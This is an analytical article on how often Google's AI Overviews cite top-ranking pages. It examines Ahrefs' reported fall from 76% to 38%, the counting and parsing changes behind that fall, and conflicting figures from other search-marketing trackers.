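# How often Google's AI Overviews cite top-ranking pages: the Ahrefs finding of a fall from 76% to 38%

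## How AI Overviews find and cite web pages

AI Overviews are short summaries, written by a language model, that Google shows at or near the top of many results pages, with links to supporting web pages. Google launched them in the United States in May 2024 and has since expanded them to most of the world. Because the summary usually appears above the ordinary links, website owners want to know whether ranking high still gets a page cited in it. The best-known figures come from Ahrefs, a company that sells search-marketing tools. In July 2025 it reported that 76% of the pages cited in overviews also ranked in the top ten for the same search, and in March 2026 it put the share at 38%. The meaning of these percentages depends on how Google chooses the links in an overview and how much of that process outsiders can see.

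### The results page

When someone searches for "how to fix a lawn that's full of weeds", an example from Google's own guidance, Google returns a search engine results page (SERP). The core of the page is a list of unpaid links, called organic results. The first might be a garden centre's advice page, followed by a university's page on turf and a newspaper column. A link's place in that list is its ranking position, and a page in the "top ten" holds one of the first ten places. The top ten only roughly matches the first page of results. In *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026) compared the links in AI Overviews with the organic results for thousands of searches and counted an average of 8.75 organic links on the first page.

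Google places search features, such as ads, a row of videos or a "People also ask" box of related questions, around and between the organic results. The AI Overview is one of these features. It combines material from several web pages, unlike the older featured snippet, which takes its text from a single page, as TechTarget's *What are Google's AI Overviews (formerly SGE)?* explains. Readers cannot switch overviews off. However, they can apply a filter that leaves only web links, according to Google's *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*.

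### How common overviews are

Estimates of how often AI Overviews appear range from under a tenth of searches to nearly all of them, mostly because studies used different sets of searches. Grossman and colleagues ran their main set of 11,500 searches on 7 and 8 December 2025. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 searches between 13 March and 21 April 2026, all from Google's public list of trending searches.

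| Searches sampled | Share with an overview | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Complex questions from Reddit | 94.6% | Grossman and colleagues |
| Factual questions | 86.2% | Grossman and colleagues |
| The same questions cut down to keywords | 76.5% | Grossman and colleagues |
| Representative searches by real users | 51.5% | Grossman and colleagues |
| Product keywords from Amazon | 17.4% | Grossman and colleagues |
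| Trending searches | 8.1% | Grossman and colleagues |
| Trending searches, all | 13.7% | Xu and colleagues |
| Trending searches phrased as questions | 64.7% | Xu and colleagues |
| Trending searches not phrased as questions | 9.5% | Xu and colleagues |

Rewording the factual questions as keywords changes the rate by about ten points. Wording also accounts for much of the low figure for trending searches. Xu and colleagues' rates imply that only about 8% of their searches were questions, so their overall rate is close to the rate for keywords. News also contributes, since Google states in *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025) that overviews may not appear for current events or breaking stories. This might also explain why the two studies disagree about politics. Grossman and colleagues found an overview on 93.8% of their political searches, while Xu and colleagues found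 markedly lower rates in politically sensitive categories than elsewhere. Google does not publish its criteria, so outside researchers cannot determine the reason for the disagreement.

The 51.5% figure is the most informative for everyday use, but it is probably too low by now. In May 2026, Google changed Search so that overviews appear reliably for natural-language questions (Roth, *Google overhauls Search with Gemini 3.5 Flash, AI Overviews, and AI agents*). By October, overviews appeared for most of the brand-name searches in tracking data described in *AI Overviews Have Spread To Most Big-Brand Searches* (Southern, 2026).

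The Ahrefs figures cover only searches that produced an overview. If Google starts showing overviews for new kinds of searches, the share of citations that go to top-ten pages can change even if Google still picks links for the old kinds in the same way.

### Where the citations appear

A citation is a link that an overview gives as a source. Grossman and colleagues counted an average of 9.24 sources per overview, about the same as the number of organic links on the page. In 2024 Google added a panel of links, which appears to the right of the overview on desktop and opens on mobile when the user taps a row of site icons. It also began testing links within the text, and announced both changes in *New ways to connect to the web with AI Overviews*. By November 2026 the formats included link icons in the text, grouped cards and carousels that the reader can expand. Readers rarely see all the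 citations at once, and some stay hidden until they press a button such as "Show all".

Some links in an overview are not citations. Search Engine Land showed that in 2025 Google began to underline some words in the text. Clicking these words starts a new Google search, while clicking the small link icons opens the side panel of outside sources. Longer overviews also have a "Show more" button. Since January 2026, according to 9to5Google's *Google AI Overviews get Gemini 3 upgrade, seamless AI Mode transfer* (2026), tapping it takes the reader into AI Mode, Google's separate conversational search, which produces its own answers and links. Anyone who counts citations has to decide which of these links to include and how many buttons to press before counting.

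### From a search to a set of links

AI Overviews use retrieval-augmented generation. A system first fetches documents relevant to a question, and a language model then writes an answer from them instead of relying only on what it learned in training. Google described its version in November 2026 in *Attribution and Factuality in Search Generative AI Features*, and Schwartz (2026) went through the steps in *Google Explains How Links Are Selected & Shown In AI Overviews*. For the lawn search, the steps would be as follows.

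1. Google takes the ranked results for the words as typed and checks that they are relevant. It passes snippets, meaning short extracts, from those pages to the model.
2. The model may run further searches on related questions and collect more pages from Google's index, the store of pages that Google has crawled.
3. The model composes the summary from this material, and the system attaches links to pages that support the statements in it.
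4. Google's systems decide which of the supporting links to display, and how. They weigh relevance and quality signals from Search ranking against a clear layout and a diverse set of sources.

Google calls the searches in step 2 query fan-out. Its guide for website owners defines this as a set of related queries that the model generates and runs at the same time to fetch additional results. For the lawn search, the guide gives three possible sub-queries: one about the best herbicides, one about keeping weeds from coming up, and "remove weeds without chemicals". An earlier guide, Google's *AI features and your website*, added that the technique lets overviews show a wider and more diverse set of links than a classic search. Both the earlier guide and the November document use the word "may" when describing fan-out, and neither indicates how often it happens or how many sub-queries it involves.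 It is also unclear when overviews began using fan-out. In March 2025 Google described it only as a feature of AI Mode, then a new experiment, and said that AI Mode would show different links from overviews because it used newer techniques.

In the same March 2025 document, Google described overviews as "built to surface information that is backed up by top web results". Because of fan-out, these may be top results for a sub-query rather than for the search the user typed. For example, a page on pulling dandelions by hand might rank third for the sub-query "remove weeds without chemicals" and fortieth for the original search. If the overview cites that page, it is still citing a top web result. Google's statement can therefore be true even if a low share of citations come from the top ten results for the original search. Several researchers have tried to reconstruct the sub-queries to test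 whether they account for most of the citations from outside the top ten.

AI Overviews can also cite pages outside the top ten without fan-out. Google's description of step 1 mentions no cut-off at position ten, so the model may receive extracts from lower-ranked pages for the original search. Step 3 then favours pages that support a particular statement. If the summary recommends a certain mowing height, a page that gives the height can earn the link ahead of a higher-ranked page that leaves it out, and even the top-ranked page may go uncited. The preference for diverse sources in step 4 can also lead to citations of lower-ranked pages. Some cited items have no organic position. For example, a video may appear on the results page only in the row of videos, and whether it counts as ranking then depends on the counting rules used.

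To be eligible for citation, a page must be in Google's index and Google must be able to show it with a snippet. Under Google's current guide, the site must also be included in generative AI features through Search Console, Google's reporting and settings tool for website owners. The earlier guide did not list this condition. A publisher who opts out can now rank first and still never appear in an overview, which lowers the top-ten share a little even if the model uses the remaining pages as before.

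### Changes since the launch

Google has tied AI Overviews to its ranking systems from the start. Google's blog post *AI Overviews*, published just after the May 2024 launch, described a customised language model that was integrated with the core web ranking systems and performed traditional search tasks, such as finding good results in the index. The feature expanded from seven countries in 2024 to 229 countries and territories in 2025, by the count that Xu and colleagues cite. In July 2025 Google reported more than two billion AI Overviews users.

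Google has changed the model behind AI Overviews several times. In May 2025 it moved overviews and AI Mode to a custom version of Gemini 2.5, a change Solis noted that week in *Google AI Mode's Query Fan-Out Technique*. In January 2026 it began using Gemini 3 Pro for some complex searches by paying subscribers, and about a week later, on 27 January, it made Gemini 3 the default for overviews worldwide. Search Engine Roundtable's *Gemini 3 Powering Google AI Overviews Globally* (2026) gives the sequence. Google announced the new default in *Just ask anything*, where it promised better responses and easier follow-up questions but did not mention any change in how overviews choose their sources.

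Ahrefs published its two figures on either side of the January switch, so the new model is an obvious possible cause of the fall, but Google usually changes several things at once. In November 2026, for example, it made Gemini 4 Hydrogen the default in AI Mode and began using it for the hardest overview questions two days into a core update, a broad revision of its ranking systems (Southern, 2026, *Google Makes Gemini 4 Hydrogen The Default Model In AI Mode*). Schwartz objected to the overlap, saying that such closely integrated systems should not change together. Any comparison of citations before and after would reflect changes in both the model and the organic rankings.

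Google was using Gemini 3.5 Flash across all of Search by 25 May 2026, according to McGill University's notice *Experts* (2026). A smaller model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, followed in July, though Search Engine Roundtable only assumes in *Google Search Using Latest Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite* (2026) that AI Overviews use it. Figures from the spring of 2026 therefore describe a system that Google has since changed at least twice.

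### What outsiders can measure

Google knows which pages each overview cites and where they rank, but it does not publish this data across sites. Search Console shows website owners only how their own pages perform, and until June 2026 it did not separate appearances in overviews from other appearances in Search. Google's *Introducing Search Generative AI performance reports in Search Console* (2026) announced the first dedicated report, initially for a subset of sites. It counts how often a site's pages appeared in AI features, broken down by page, country, device and date. Schwartz (2026) reported in *New Google Search Console Generative AI Click, Query & Impression Share Data* that Google added clicks, groups of related searches and "impression share" on 1 December 2026. Impression share measures how often the AI responses for a group of searches included a link to the owner's site, and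 it is the closest measure to a citation rate that Google offers. Because it covers only one site at a time, it can't be used to calculate the share of cited pages that rank in the top ten, which requires all the cited and ranked pages for each search.

Researchers and companies collect results pages themselves. Xu and colleagues wrote a program that opens a Chrome browser with no history or cookies, types each search one character at a time to avoid looking automated, and waits for the page to load. Because Google keeps changing the page's code, the program finds the overview by its icon rather than by a fixed position. It then clicks "Show more" and saves the text and citations. They ran all their searches from a data centre in Northern Virginia, and they limit their conclusions to what American users see. Grossman and colleagues bought their results pages from SerpAPI, a commercial collection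 service, which they set to imitate a phone in Newark, New Jersey.

Such methods capture the links on display but miss the pages that the model used without citing and the sub-queries that led to them. For a while early in 2026, a browser extension built by the search consultancy Resoneo (2026) could recover the full list of pages an overview drew on, but by July Google had changed its pages and the extension could no longer do this.

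## The two Ahrefs studies and what changed between them

For both figures, Ahrefs compared the web addresses cited in each overview with Google's results for the same search. Louise Linehan, a content marketer at Ahrefs, wrote up both studies, working with the company's data scientist Xibeijia Guan. They counted many more links per overview the second time, which can lower the share that rank in the top ten even if Google changes nothing.

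### July 2025: the three most visible links

Linehan's *76% of AI Overview Citations Pull From the Top 10*, published on 21 July 2025, covers 1.9 million citations from 1 million AI Overviews. She counted only the three most visible citations in each overview. Of these, 76.1% went to pages in the top ten for the same search, 9.5% to pages in positions 11 to 100, and 14.4% to pages outside the top 100.

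Linehan also reported the median rank of the cited pages, which was 2 for the first link in an overview, 4 for the second and 5 for the third. In one of the article's charts, the median for the third link is 8, and she does not explain the difference. With either figure, links further down the overview's list tended to go to lower-ranked pages. Half of the first links went to pages between positions 1 and 4, while the ranks for the second and third links varied more widely.

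The totals average 1.9 citations per overview, well below the limit of three. If every overview had at least one citation, at most 45% can have had three, and the rest had one or two. It is unclear from the article whether Google displayed only one or two links in those overviews or Ahrefs failed to detect some of them.

Linehan concluded that overview citations were "still largely driven by traditional search success". She briefly tested whether query fan-out explained the lower-ranked citations, but the results were not what she expected.

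### March 2026: every link Ahrefs could detect

Linehan (2026) published the update, *38% of AI Overview Citations Pull From The Top 10*, on 2 March 2026. It covered the results pages for 863,000 keywords (search terms) and 4 million URLs cited in the AI Overviews on those pages. The data came from Brand Radar, an Ahrefs product that tracks how often AI services mention and cite a company.

Linehan mentioned that, since the first study, Google had moved AI Overviews to Gemini 3 and Ahrefs had improved its parsing, the step that extracts the overview's links from the results page's code. She said the new parser could detect "even more of the citations", but not how many more or when Ahrefs introduced it. Bek's *Ahrefs Changelog*, the company's running list of product changes, has no entry for it and none at all between 17 December 2025 and 1 April 2026.

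This time Ahrefs calculated the shares in two ways. The first included everything on the results page and treated each ad, featured snippet, "People also ask" box, row of videos and organic result as a separate block. A cited page counted as "top ten" if it appeared in one of the first ten blocks. The second used only the organic results.

| Where the cited page appeared | July 2025 | March 2026, all blocks | March 2026, organic results only |
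|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten | 76.1% | 37.9% | 37.1% |
| 11 to 100 | 9.5% | 31.2% | 26.2% |
| Outside the top 100 | 14.4% | 31.0% | 36.7% |

The two tests can classify the same page differently. For example, a results page might have an ad, four organic results, a "People also ask" box, a row of videos and six more organic results, in that order. A video that appears only in the row of videos is in block 7, so it is in the top ten under the first test but has no rank under the second. The tenth organic result is in block 13, so it is in the top ten only under the second test. Counting search features therefore adds some pages to the top ten and pushes others out, and in the Ahrefs data these effects nearly cancelled out.

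Counting only organic results raises the share of citations from outside the top 100 by 5.7 percentage points, or about 230,000 of the 4 million citations. Linehan took this to mean that AI Overviews sometimes cite pages that appear in search features but not among the regular results.

The July 2025 article does not specify whether Ahrefs counted blocks or organic results. This hardly affects the headline comparison, because the fall is 38 points by one test and 39 by the other. In the second test, about 17 of the 39 points went to pages in positions 11 to 100 and about 22 to pages outside the top 100. The fall therefore comes partly from ordinary pages ranked below the top ten, which account for a much larger share of citations than before, as well as from videos and other pages without an organic rank.

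### How counting more links lowers the share

Linehan compared the 38% with the 76% without mentioning that the earlier study had counted at most three links per overview. She did not describe any limit for the new study, and it can't have been three, because 4 million URLs across 863,000 searches is an average of more than four per search.

Suppose an AI Overview on getting rid of weeds cites eight pages. Three links are visible at first, and the other five appear when the reader presses "Show all".

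| Link | Visible at once? | Organic position | In the top ten? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 2 | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | 4 | Yes |
| 3 | Yes | 17 | No |
| 4 | No | 7 | Yes |
| 5 | No | 26 | No |
| 6 | No | 48 | No |
| 7 | No | Outside the top 100 | No |
| 8 | No | Outside the top 100 | No |

Of the three visible links, two are in the top ten, a share of 67%. Counting all eight links raises the number in the top ten to three but lowers the share to 38%, even though the overview and the rankings are the same.

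The share falls in this example because the hidden links go to lower-ranked pages than the visible ones. If all five hidden links had gone to top-ten pages, counting them would have raised the share to 88%. Counting hidden links can therefore raise or lower the share, depending on which pages Google puts behind the button. The July 2025 medians suggest that those pages rank lower, since the median rank dropped between the first link and the third, but Ahrefs published nothing about links after the third.

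A better parser can have a similar effect. It may find both hidden links and visible ones that the old parser missed, so it could change the results even if Ahrefs had kept the limit of three.

Ahrefs published another study between the two counts, on 11 November 2025. Linehan's *AI Overviews Change Every 2 Days (But Never Change Their Mind)* used a month of Brand Radar data on about 43,000 keywords. From one capture of an overview to the next, 45.5% of the cited URLs changed, which she described as approximately one URL. That implies an average of about 2.2 cited URLs per overview, but the estimate is loose because "approximately one" is a rounded number. She may instead have measured the overlap against all the distinct URLs in both captures, as she did for the names of people and companies, in which case the average would be about 3.4. Both estimates are below the March 2026 figure of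 4.6.

Grossman and colleagues counted a much higher average, 9.24 sources, in December 2025. They used different searches and a different collection service, so the gap does not measure how many links Ahrefs missed. But their count does show that long source lists were common before Gemini 3, so the rise in Ahrefs' own count is less likely to have come entirely from Google adding links.

In one example from the November study, Ahrefs recorded three citations in the overview for "renter's insurance" on 21 October 2025 and twelve a week later, including two of the original three. The rankings barely changed during that week, with a similarity of 93% on the Ahrefs scale. Google may have written a longer overview with more sources, or displayed them in a way that Ahrefs could read more easily. Ahrefs may also have started using a better parser by then.

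### Citations per overview

Ahrefs did not publish the average number of top-ten citations per overview, but dividing its totals gives an estimate. The first two rows below and the top-ten share are Ahrefs' figures. The March 2026 share comes from the test that covered all blocks. The other rows are calculated from these figures.

| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Citations counted | 1.9 million | 4 million |
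| Overviews | 1 million | 863,000 (assuming one per keyword) |
| Citations per overview | 1.9 | 4.6 |
| Top-ten share | 76.1% | 37.9% |
| Citations in the top ten, per overview | 1.45 | 1.76 |
| Other citations, per overview | 0.45 | 2.88 |

The top-ten share halved even though the number of top-ten citations per overview rose slightly, from 1.45 to 1.76, or to 1.72 if only organic results count. The share fell because Ahrefs counted more than six times as many citations per overview from outside the top ten.

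This calculation assumes, among other things, that the published totals are close to the real ones. Linehan described the 4 million as more than double the earlier total, so the real figure must be at least 3.8 million, which would still give 1.67 top-ten citations per overview. The 2025 total of "1M" overviews is less certain. If the true number was below about 820,000, the 2025 average would be above 1.76, and the apparent rise would actually be a fall.

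The calculation also assumes that Ahrefs captured one overview for each keyword in 2026. Linehan's phrase "863K keyword SERPs" suggests one results page per keyword, but she did not state that every page had an overview. The real average per overview is higher than 4.6 if some pages had none, and lower if Ahrefs captured some keywords more than once. Two captures per keyword, for example, would mean 0.88 top-ten citations per overview, which would reverse the conclusion.

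Lastly, the two studies probably covered different keywords, and neither article explains how Ahrefs chose them. Ahrefs' *Across 75,000 Brands, YouTube Mentions Are the Strongest Signal of AI Visibility* reports overviews for 9.5% of single-word searches but 46.4% of searches with seven or more words. A sample with more long searches could easily have longer source lists and a different top-ten share. Only comparing the same searches at both dates would remove this problem.

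The average of 4.6 looks reasonable. Caci (2026) counted about five sources per overview in *AI Overviews Study*, which covered 405,576 overviews for Surfer, another company that sells AI search tracking. Both averages are about half of what Grossman and colleagues found, so even the second Ahrefs study may have missed some citations.

### How much of the fall could come from counting

If overviews already had 4.6 citations on average in July 2025 and Ahrefs counted only 1.9 of them, the top-ten share of all citations in 2025 depends on how many of the other 2.7 per overview went to top-ten pages. The table below shows the result for three possible values. The last column shows how much of the 38-point fall is left for other causes to explain, such as a change at Google or a different mix of searches.

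| Top-ten share of the uncounted links in 2025 (assumed) | Top-ten share of all links in 2025 | Fall due to counting | Fall due to other causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11% | 38% | 38 points | 0 points |
| 30% | 49% | 27 points | 11 points |
| 50% | 61% | 15 points | 23 points |

Fuller counting could therefore account for the whole fall, but only if about one in nine of the uncounted links went to a top-ten page. That would be a steep drop from the third visible link, where a median rank of 5 or even 8 means that at least half of the links that ranked at all went to top-ten pages. But Google uses ranking signals when it decides which links to display, so it could well show its highest-ranked sources first and hide the rest. Choosing between the rows of the table would require data on the links hidden in 2025.

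The assumption of 4.6 citations per overview in 2025 may also be wrong. If overviews cited fewer pages then, Google itself added some of the extra links, and the top-ten share really did fall. The share can fall without top-ten pages losing citations. If an overview used to cite two top-ten pages and one other page, and now cites the same two and four others, its top-ten share has fallen from 67% to 33%. The two top-ten pages now have more competition for the reader's attention.

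The recorded number of top-ten citations per overview did not fall, which is good evidence against reading the two percentages as a simple halving, but it does not show that Google still cites top-ten pages as often as before. The 2025 figure of 1.45 counts only citations among the three most visible links, so the full number was probably higher. If the uncounted links included many top-ten pages, as in the last row of the table, the full number was about 2.8 per overview, and the 2026 figure of 1.76 would be a substantial drop.

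Ahrefs could resolve much of this by applying the July 2025 rule to the March 2026 overviews it already collected, counting only the three most visible links in each. Linehan did not report that figure, which would be far easier to compare with the 76%. If it were near 76%, the limit of three links would explain most of the fall. A figure near 38% would make it much more likely that Google changed something, although the different keywords and the better parser would still complicate the comparison.

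### Ahrefs' explanation and its critics

Linehan attributed the fall mainly to Google's overviews "relying less on the direct search results" and more on pages that rank for fan-out sub-queries. She tentatively suggested that Gemini 3 might be generating more of these sub-queries, or broader ones, so that fewer of the resulting pages would also rank for the original search. She mentioned the better parser only in her introduction, as one reason for repeating the study, and did not discuss it when interpreting the result.

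Parts of her account go beyond what Google has published. She wrote that Google had confirmed it uses fan-out whenever a search triggers an AI response, but Google wrote only that it "may" do so. She also wrote that the pages appearing most often across the sub-queries are the ones cited, but Google's description includes no such rule.

The trade press noticed the problem with the comparison immediately. In Search Engine Journal's *Google AI Overview Citations From Top-Ranking Pages Drop Sharply*, Matt Southern warned that the better parser made the two datasets "not directly comparable". Some of the drop, he wrote, could come from detecting citations that Ahrefs had previously missed. He presented this as one of two explanations given by Ahrefs, though Linehan had not offered it as one. He did not mention the limit of three links, which is a larger difference and easier to check. Despite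 his warning, he treated the fall as real in much of the article. He noted that the tracking company BrightEdge had published an even lower share, and called the speed of the change "worth watching".

Ahrefs also has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells Brand Radar, the tool that supplied the data. When Ahrefs published the first study, Brand Radar's data cost $199 a month for one AI platform or $699 for all five, according to Bek. If overviews mostly cited the top ten, a site owner could learn a good deal about citations from an ordinary rank tracker, so a lower top-ten share gives site owners more reason to pay for separate citation tracking. The March article recommends Brand Radar and an Ahrefs writing tool that generates possible fan-out queries and measures how well a page covers them.

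Ahrefs' commercial interest is a reason to check the work, not to dismiss it. The company also sells rank tracking, and its July 2025 article used the opposite finding to promote both kinds of product. Ahrefs published enough detail for outsiders to discover the limit of three links and calculate the averages above. Its interest is more visible in how it has presented the result since then.

### What Ahrefs has published since March 2026

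Summaries of the result left out the caveats. The search description of the March article reads "down from 76% a year ago", although the two studies were published just over seven months apart. It also does not mention parsing. In May 2026 Ahrefs included the March result, not a new count, in a benchmark report that collected 13 of its studies. Tamara (2026), summarising that report for the marketing agency Momentic, listed the 37.9% as "down from about 76%".

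Ahrefs' *9 AI Search Myths, Debunked by 15 Million Data Points* (2026) is a sponsored article that ran in August in Search Engine Journal, which had printed the warning about comparability five months earlier. It repeats the figures of 863,000 results pages and 4 million citations but leaves out the change in parsing. It also states as fact that Google "has put more emphasis on query fan-out", which Linehan had only cautiously suggested. The chart labels the 37.9% as a share of organic rankings, but the organic figure was 37.1%, and the 37.9% comes from the test that included ads and search features.

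In the same article, Ahrefs uses the 38% to reject the idea that pages on the first page of results are more likely to be cited, but the data do not support this. In the organic test, the top ten positions received 37.1% of the citations, or about 3.7% per position. The 90 positions from 11 to 100 received 26.2%, or about 0.3% each. An average position in the top ten therefore received roughly 13 times as many citations as an average position from 11 to 100. The same calculation gives a ratio of about 72 for July 2025, so the advantage looks smaller than it did but is still large, though the doubts about comparing the two studies apply here too. The data do support the article's heading, which says that a first-page ranking does not guarantee a citation.

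Ahrefs does not appear to have repeated the count since March 2026, though it has published other research on citations. Makosiewicz and Guan (2026), in *How Stable Are AI Citations?*, followed about 37,500 citations in five AI tools for 20 days to measure how long they last. Ong (2026), in *The 50 Most-Cited Websites in Google AI Overviews (November 2026)*, ranks websites by their share of citations in a monthly updated list. Neither measures the top-ten share across a large set of searches. The July 2025 article was still online in late November 2026 with its original figure and no link to the update, so readers may still take the 76% as current.

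A third count would be comparable with the second only if its data were chosen carefully. On 22 May 2026 Ahrefs added a new collection of AI Overviews to Brand Radar, covering longer, more conversational questions. It kept the older collection, which includes short search terms, and renamed it "AIO (search queries)". Even if Google had not changed how it selects sources, the share of cited pages ranking in the top ten would differ between the new collection and the March study, partly because people word the searches differently.

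## What other commercial trackers found

Other companies that sell search tracking have made the same comparison as Ahrefs and got very different results. In July 2025, when Ahrefs reported a top-ten share of 76%, its competitor BrightEdge measured 16.6%. This gap of almost 60 points is larger than the fall between Ahrefs' two studies.

The 16.6% comes from BrightEdge's *AI Overviews at the One-Year Mark*, published in February 2026. seoClarity compared citations with rankings for 362,000 US desktop searches on one day in October 2025. In *The State of AI Overviews in 2024*, Khromova (2024) reported a similar comparison by the tracking company SE Ranking. The trade press covered two more comparisons from 2024. Search Engine Roundtable's *Half Google AI Overviews Links Overlap With Top Search Results* (2024) describes one by Rich Sanger and Laurence O'Toole of Authoritas, and Search Engine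 Land's *75% of Google AI Overview links come from top 12 organic rankings* describes one by Botify and DemandSphere. The table also includes Caci's Surfer study.

| Tracker | Date of the data | Sample | Citations per overview | Ranking depth | Top-ten share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surfer, Caci | Probably June 2024 | 405,576 overviews | About 5 | 10 | 52% |
| Authoritas, in Search Engine Roundtable | Published September 2024 | 2,358 overviews | 8.9 | "Top organic" results | 46% |
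| SE Ranking, Khromova | 19 November 2024 | 18,767 overviews | 6.8 | 100 | 39% |
| Botify and DemandSphere, in Search Engine Land | Published late 2024 | Over 120,000 searches | – | – | 75% in the top 12 |
| BrightEdge | February to July 2025 | – | – | 100 | 16–17% |
| Ahrefs | Published July 2025 | 1 million overviews | 1.9 (three at most) | 100 | 76% |
| seoClarity | 12 October 2025 | 362,000 overviews | 5 to 14 | 20 | 32% |
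| Ahrefs, Linehan | Published March 2026 | 863,000 results pages | 4.6 | 100 | 37–38% |

In SE Ranking's November 2024 data, about 39% of AI Overview links (50,062 of 127,985) went to pages in the top ten. That is close to the 38% Ahrefs published in March 2026, but it dates from eight months before Ahrefs reported 76%. Khromova did not publish the 39% figure itself. She wrote that 62% of links went to pages in the top 100 and that 63% of those went to the top ten, and multiplying the two gives 39%. The same calculation gives 41% for July 2024 and 42% for a British sample in November.

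SE Ranking's data are also inconsistent, because the overall top-ten share is 39% but the highest share for any subject area, food and drink, is only 34%. An overall average can't be higher than its highest part, so some of the totals must count links differently. Any correction towards the subject figures would lower the 39%, moving it even further from 76%.

### BrightEdge's series

BrightEdge checks every week whether the pages cited in AI Overviews also rank in the organic results. From February to July 2025, the monthly share of citations that ranked in the top ten stayed between 16.1% and 16.9%. The share that ranked anywhere in the top 100 rose from 48.7% to 53.1% over the same months, so the growth came from pages in positions 11 to 100.

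BrightEdge's *AI Overview Citations Now 54% from Organic Rankings* had already described the longer trend in September 2025. The share of citations that went to top-100 pages was 32.3% in May 2024, when overviews launched, and 54.5% sixteen months later. It barely moved until August 2024, then grew by up to three percentage points a month until January 2025, and more slowly after that. BrightEdge's *AI Overview Citations are Converging with Organic Rankings*, a set of slides on the same data, suggests that 54% may be Google's "target equilibrium", though Google has published nothing about such a target.

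Part of the rise may come from changes in what trackers could collect. According to seoClarity, on 15 August 2024, just before BrightEdge's numbers started to climb, Google began showing overviews to people who were not signed in. Automated tools usually search without signing in, so they may have started to collect a different set of overviews.

BrightEdge's 54% is the share of citations that went to pages in the top 100, but the press has often misread it. Neither the September headline nor Search Engine Journal's *Google AI Overviews Overlaps Organic Search By 54%* mentions the top 100. In BrightEdge's September report, out of every 100 citations, about 17 went to the top ten, 38 to positions 11 to 100, and 45 to pages outside the top 100. The 54% and the 17% therefore describe the same citations, so one can't have fallen to the other. When Search Engine Journal reported the March 2026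 Ahrefs study, however, it listed 75% for late 2024, 54% for October 2025 and "between 17% and 38%" for the present, which looks like one number falling steadily.

The 17% figure is also based on older data than its date suggests. BrightEdge published it on 12 February 2026, about two weeks after Gemini 3 became the default model, and has since labelled it "February 2026" in marketing material. The monthly table behind it ends in July 2025, six months before the switch, so it can't confirm the fall that Ahrefs reported in March or show any effect of Gemini 3. It does show that BrightEdge was already finding a very low top-ten share when Ahrefs was finding a very high one.

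Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overview-organic ranking overlap drops after core update* reported that BrightEdge's top-ten share fell from 16% to 15% after Google's March 2025 core update, and called this one-point drop "a major shift". BrightEdge's later monthly table put the share at 16.1% in March and 16.9% in April, so any drop was brief.

### Differences between industries

BrightEdge also compared nine industries, using two snapshots taken a year apart.

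| Industry | Top-ten share, a year earlier | Top-ten share, latest | Outside the top 100, latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthcare | 23.9% | 24.0% | 22.5% |
| Education | 26.9% | 23.1% | 28.2% |
| Business technology | 23.9% | 22.6% | 28.1% |
| Insurance | 22.7% | 22.4% | 28.3% |
| Entertainment | 3.2% | 18.5% | 46.6% |
| Travel | 5.7% | 17.7% | 47.8% |
| Online shopping | 2.9% | 13.4% | 61.5% |
| Finance | 7.6% | 11.3% | 65.7% |
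| Restaurants | 5.1% | 9.3% | 76.0% |

BrightEdge gives a range of 24% in healthcare to 11% in finance, although its own figure for restaurants is below 11%. It suggests that Google relies on trusted, high-ranking sites for health questions. That would not explain why the share for finance, where bad advice can also do serious harm, is less than half the share for healthcare.

The latest column is labelled "Today" and has no date. If it dates from February 2026, it would be evidence against a general fall, because the top-ten share rose in six of the nine industries. However, the snapshots conflict with BrightEdge's September report, in which the top-100 share for online shopping stayed at around 22% to 23% from May 2024 to September 2025. In the earlier snapshot, that share was only 7.1%. BrightEdge may have changed its keywords or its method between the two reports. The differences between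 industries are probably real, since both reports have healthcare near the top and restaurants at the bottom, but the year-on-year changes are much less reliable.

### The age of Surfer's 52%

The Surfer study's data are much older than its current page. The page is dated 18 September 2026 and was updated on 5 November, which makes the study look like the newest in the table. Caci does not give a collection date, but the marketing agency Rank My Business (2025) repeated the same figures in a blog post dated 1 December 2025, before the switch to Gemini 3. The study's 52% therefore does not show that the top-ten share had recovered since March.

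The study contains signs of an even earlier date. Caci found no significant difference between overviews with Search Labs on and off. Search Labs is Google's opt-in programme for experimental features, where overviews ran before their public launch. An earlier copy of the study, Caci's *Google AI Overviews Study*, lists the labels in Google's page code that identified shopping sources, such as "SGEShoppingProduct". SGE stands for Search Generative Experience, Google's name for the feature before May 2024.

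The best evidence is an article by the search consultant Kevin Indig, Search Engine Journal's *AI On Innovation*. Indig analysed 546,513 rows of overview data that Surfer had collected in June. He did not name the year, but he wrote about the May 2024 launch as a recent event. About half of his data came from Google's test environment, and several of his results closely match Caci's:

| | Indig | Caci |
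|---|---|---|
| Average length of an overview | 996 characters (public), 1,019 (test) | 984 characters |
| Overviews containing the exact search | 5.1% (public), 7% (test) | 5.4% |
| Overviews without any source | 0.85% | Under 1% |
| English searches | 85%, or about 465,000 | 405,576 after filtering |

The two articles probably use the same data. If so, Surfer's 52% dates from June 2024, a month after AI Overviews launched, and isn't evidence about 2026.

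Indig reported that 59.6% of citations were outside the top 20, which leaves about 40% inside it, while Caci found 52% in the top ten alone. The difference may come from how Indig counted. He divided the 1.1 million unique URLs that appeared in both the overviews and the top 20 by 2.7 million "total" URLs in overviews. That total is about five per overview, the same as Caci's average, so it probably includes repeated citations of the same page. Dividing unique pages by all citations makes the overlap look too small.

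### Overviews that cite at least one top-ten page

Some trackers report overlaps of 90% or more. They count every overview that cites at least one top-ranking page, even if the other nine pages it cites are not top-ranking. These figures mean that Google rarely ignores the top results altogether, but they don't measure what share of the citations goes to those results.

The two measures can give very different results for the same overviews. In SE Ranking's data from November 2024, 92.4% of overviews linked to at least one website from the top ten, but only 39% of links went to a top-ten page. In seoClarity's October 2025 data, the figures were 90% and 32%.

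High results on this measure are almost inevitable when overviews cite several pages. Suppose each citation has the same chance, p, of going to a top-ten page, and that the citations are independent of each other. An overview with n citations then has a probability of 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ of citing at least one. The results for three combinations close to the trackers' figures are:

| Citations per overview (n) | Top-ten share (p) | Overviews with at least one top-ten page |
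|---|---|---|
| 2 | 76% | 94% |
| 5 | 38% | 91% |
| 11 | 17% | 87% |

These are only rough values, because real citations are not independent. Some searches draw on the top results much more than others. But the values show that the top-ten share can fall from 76% to 17% while this measure falls by only seven points.

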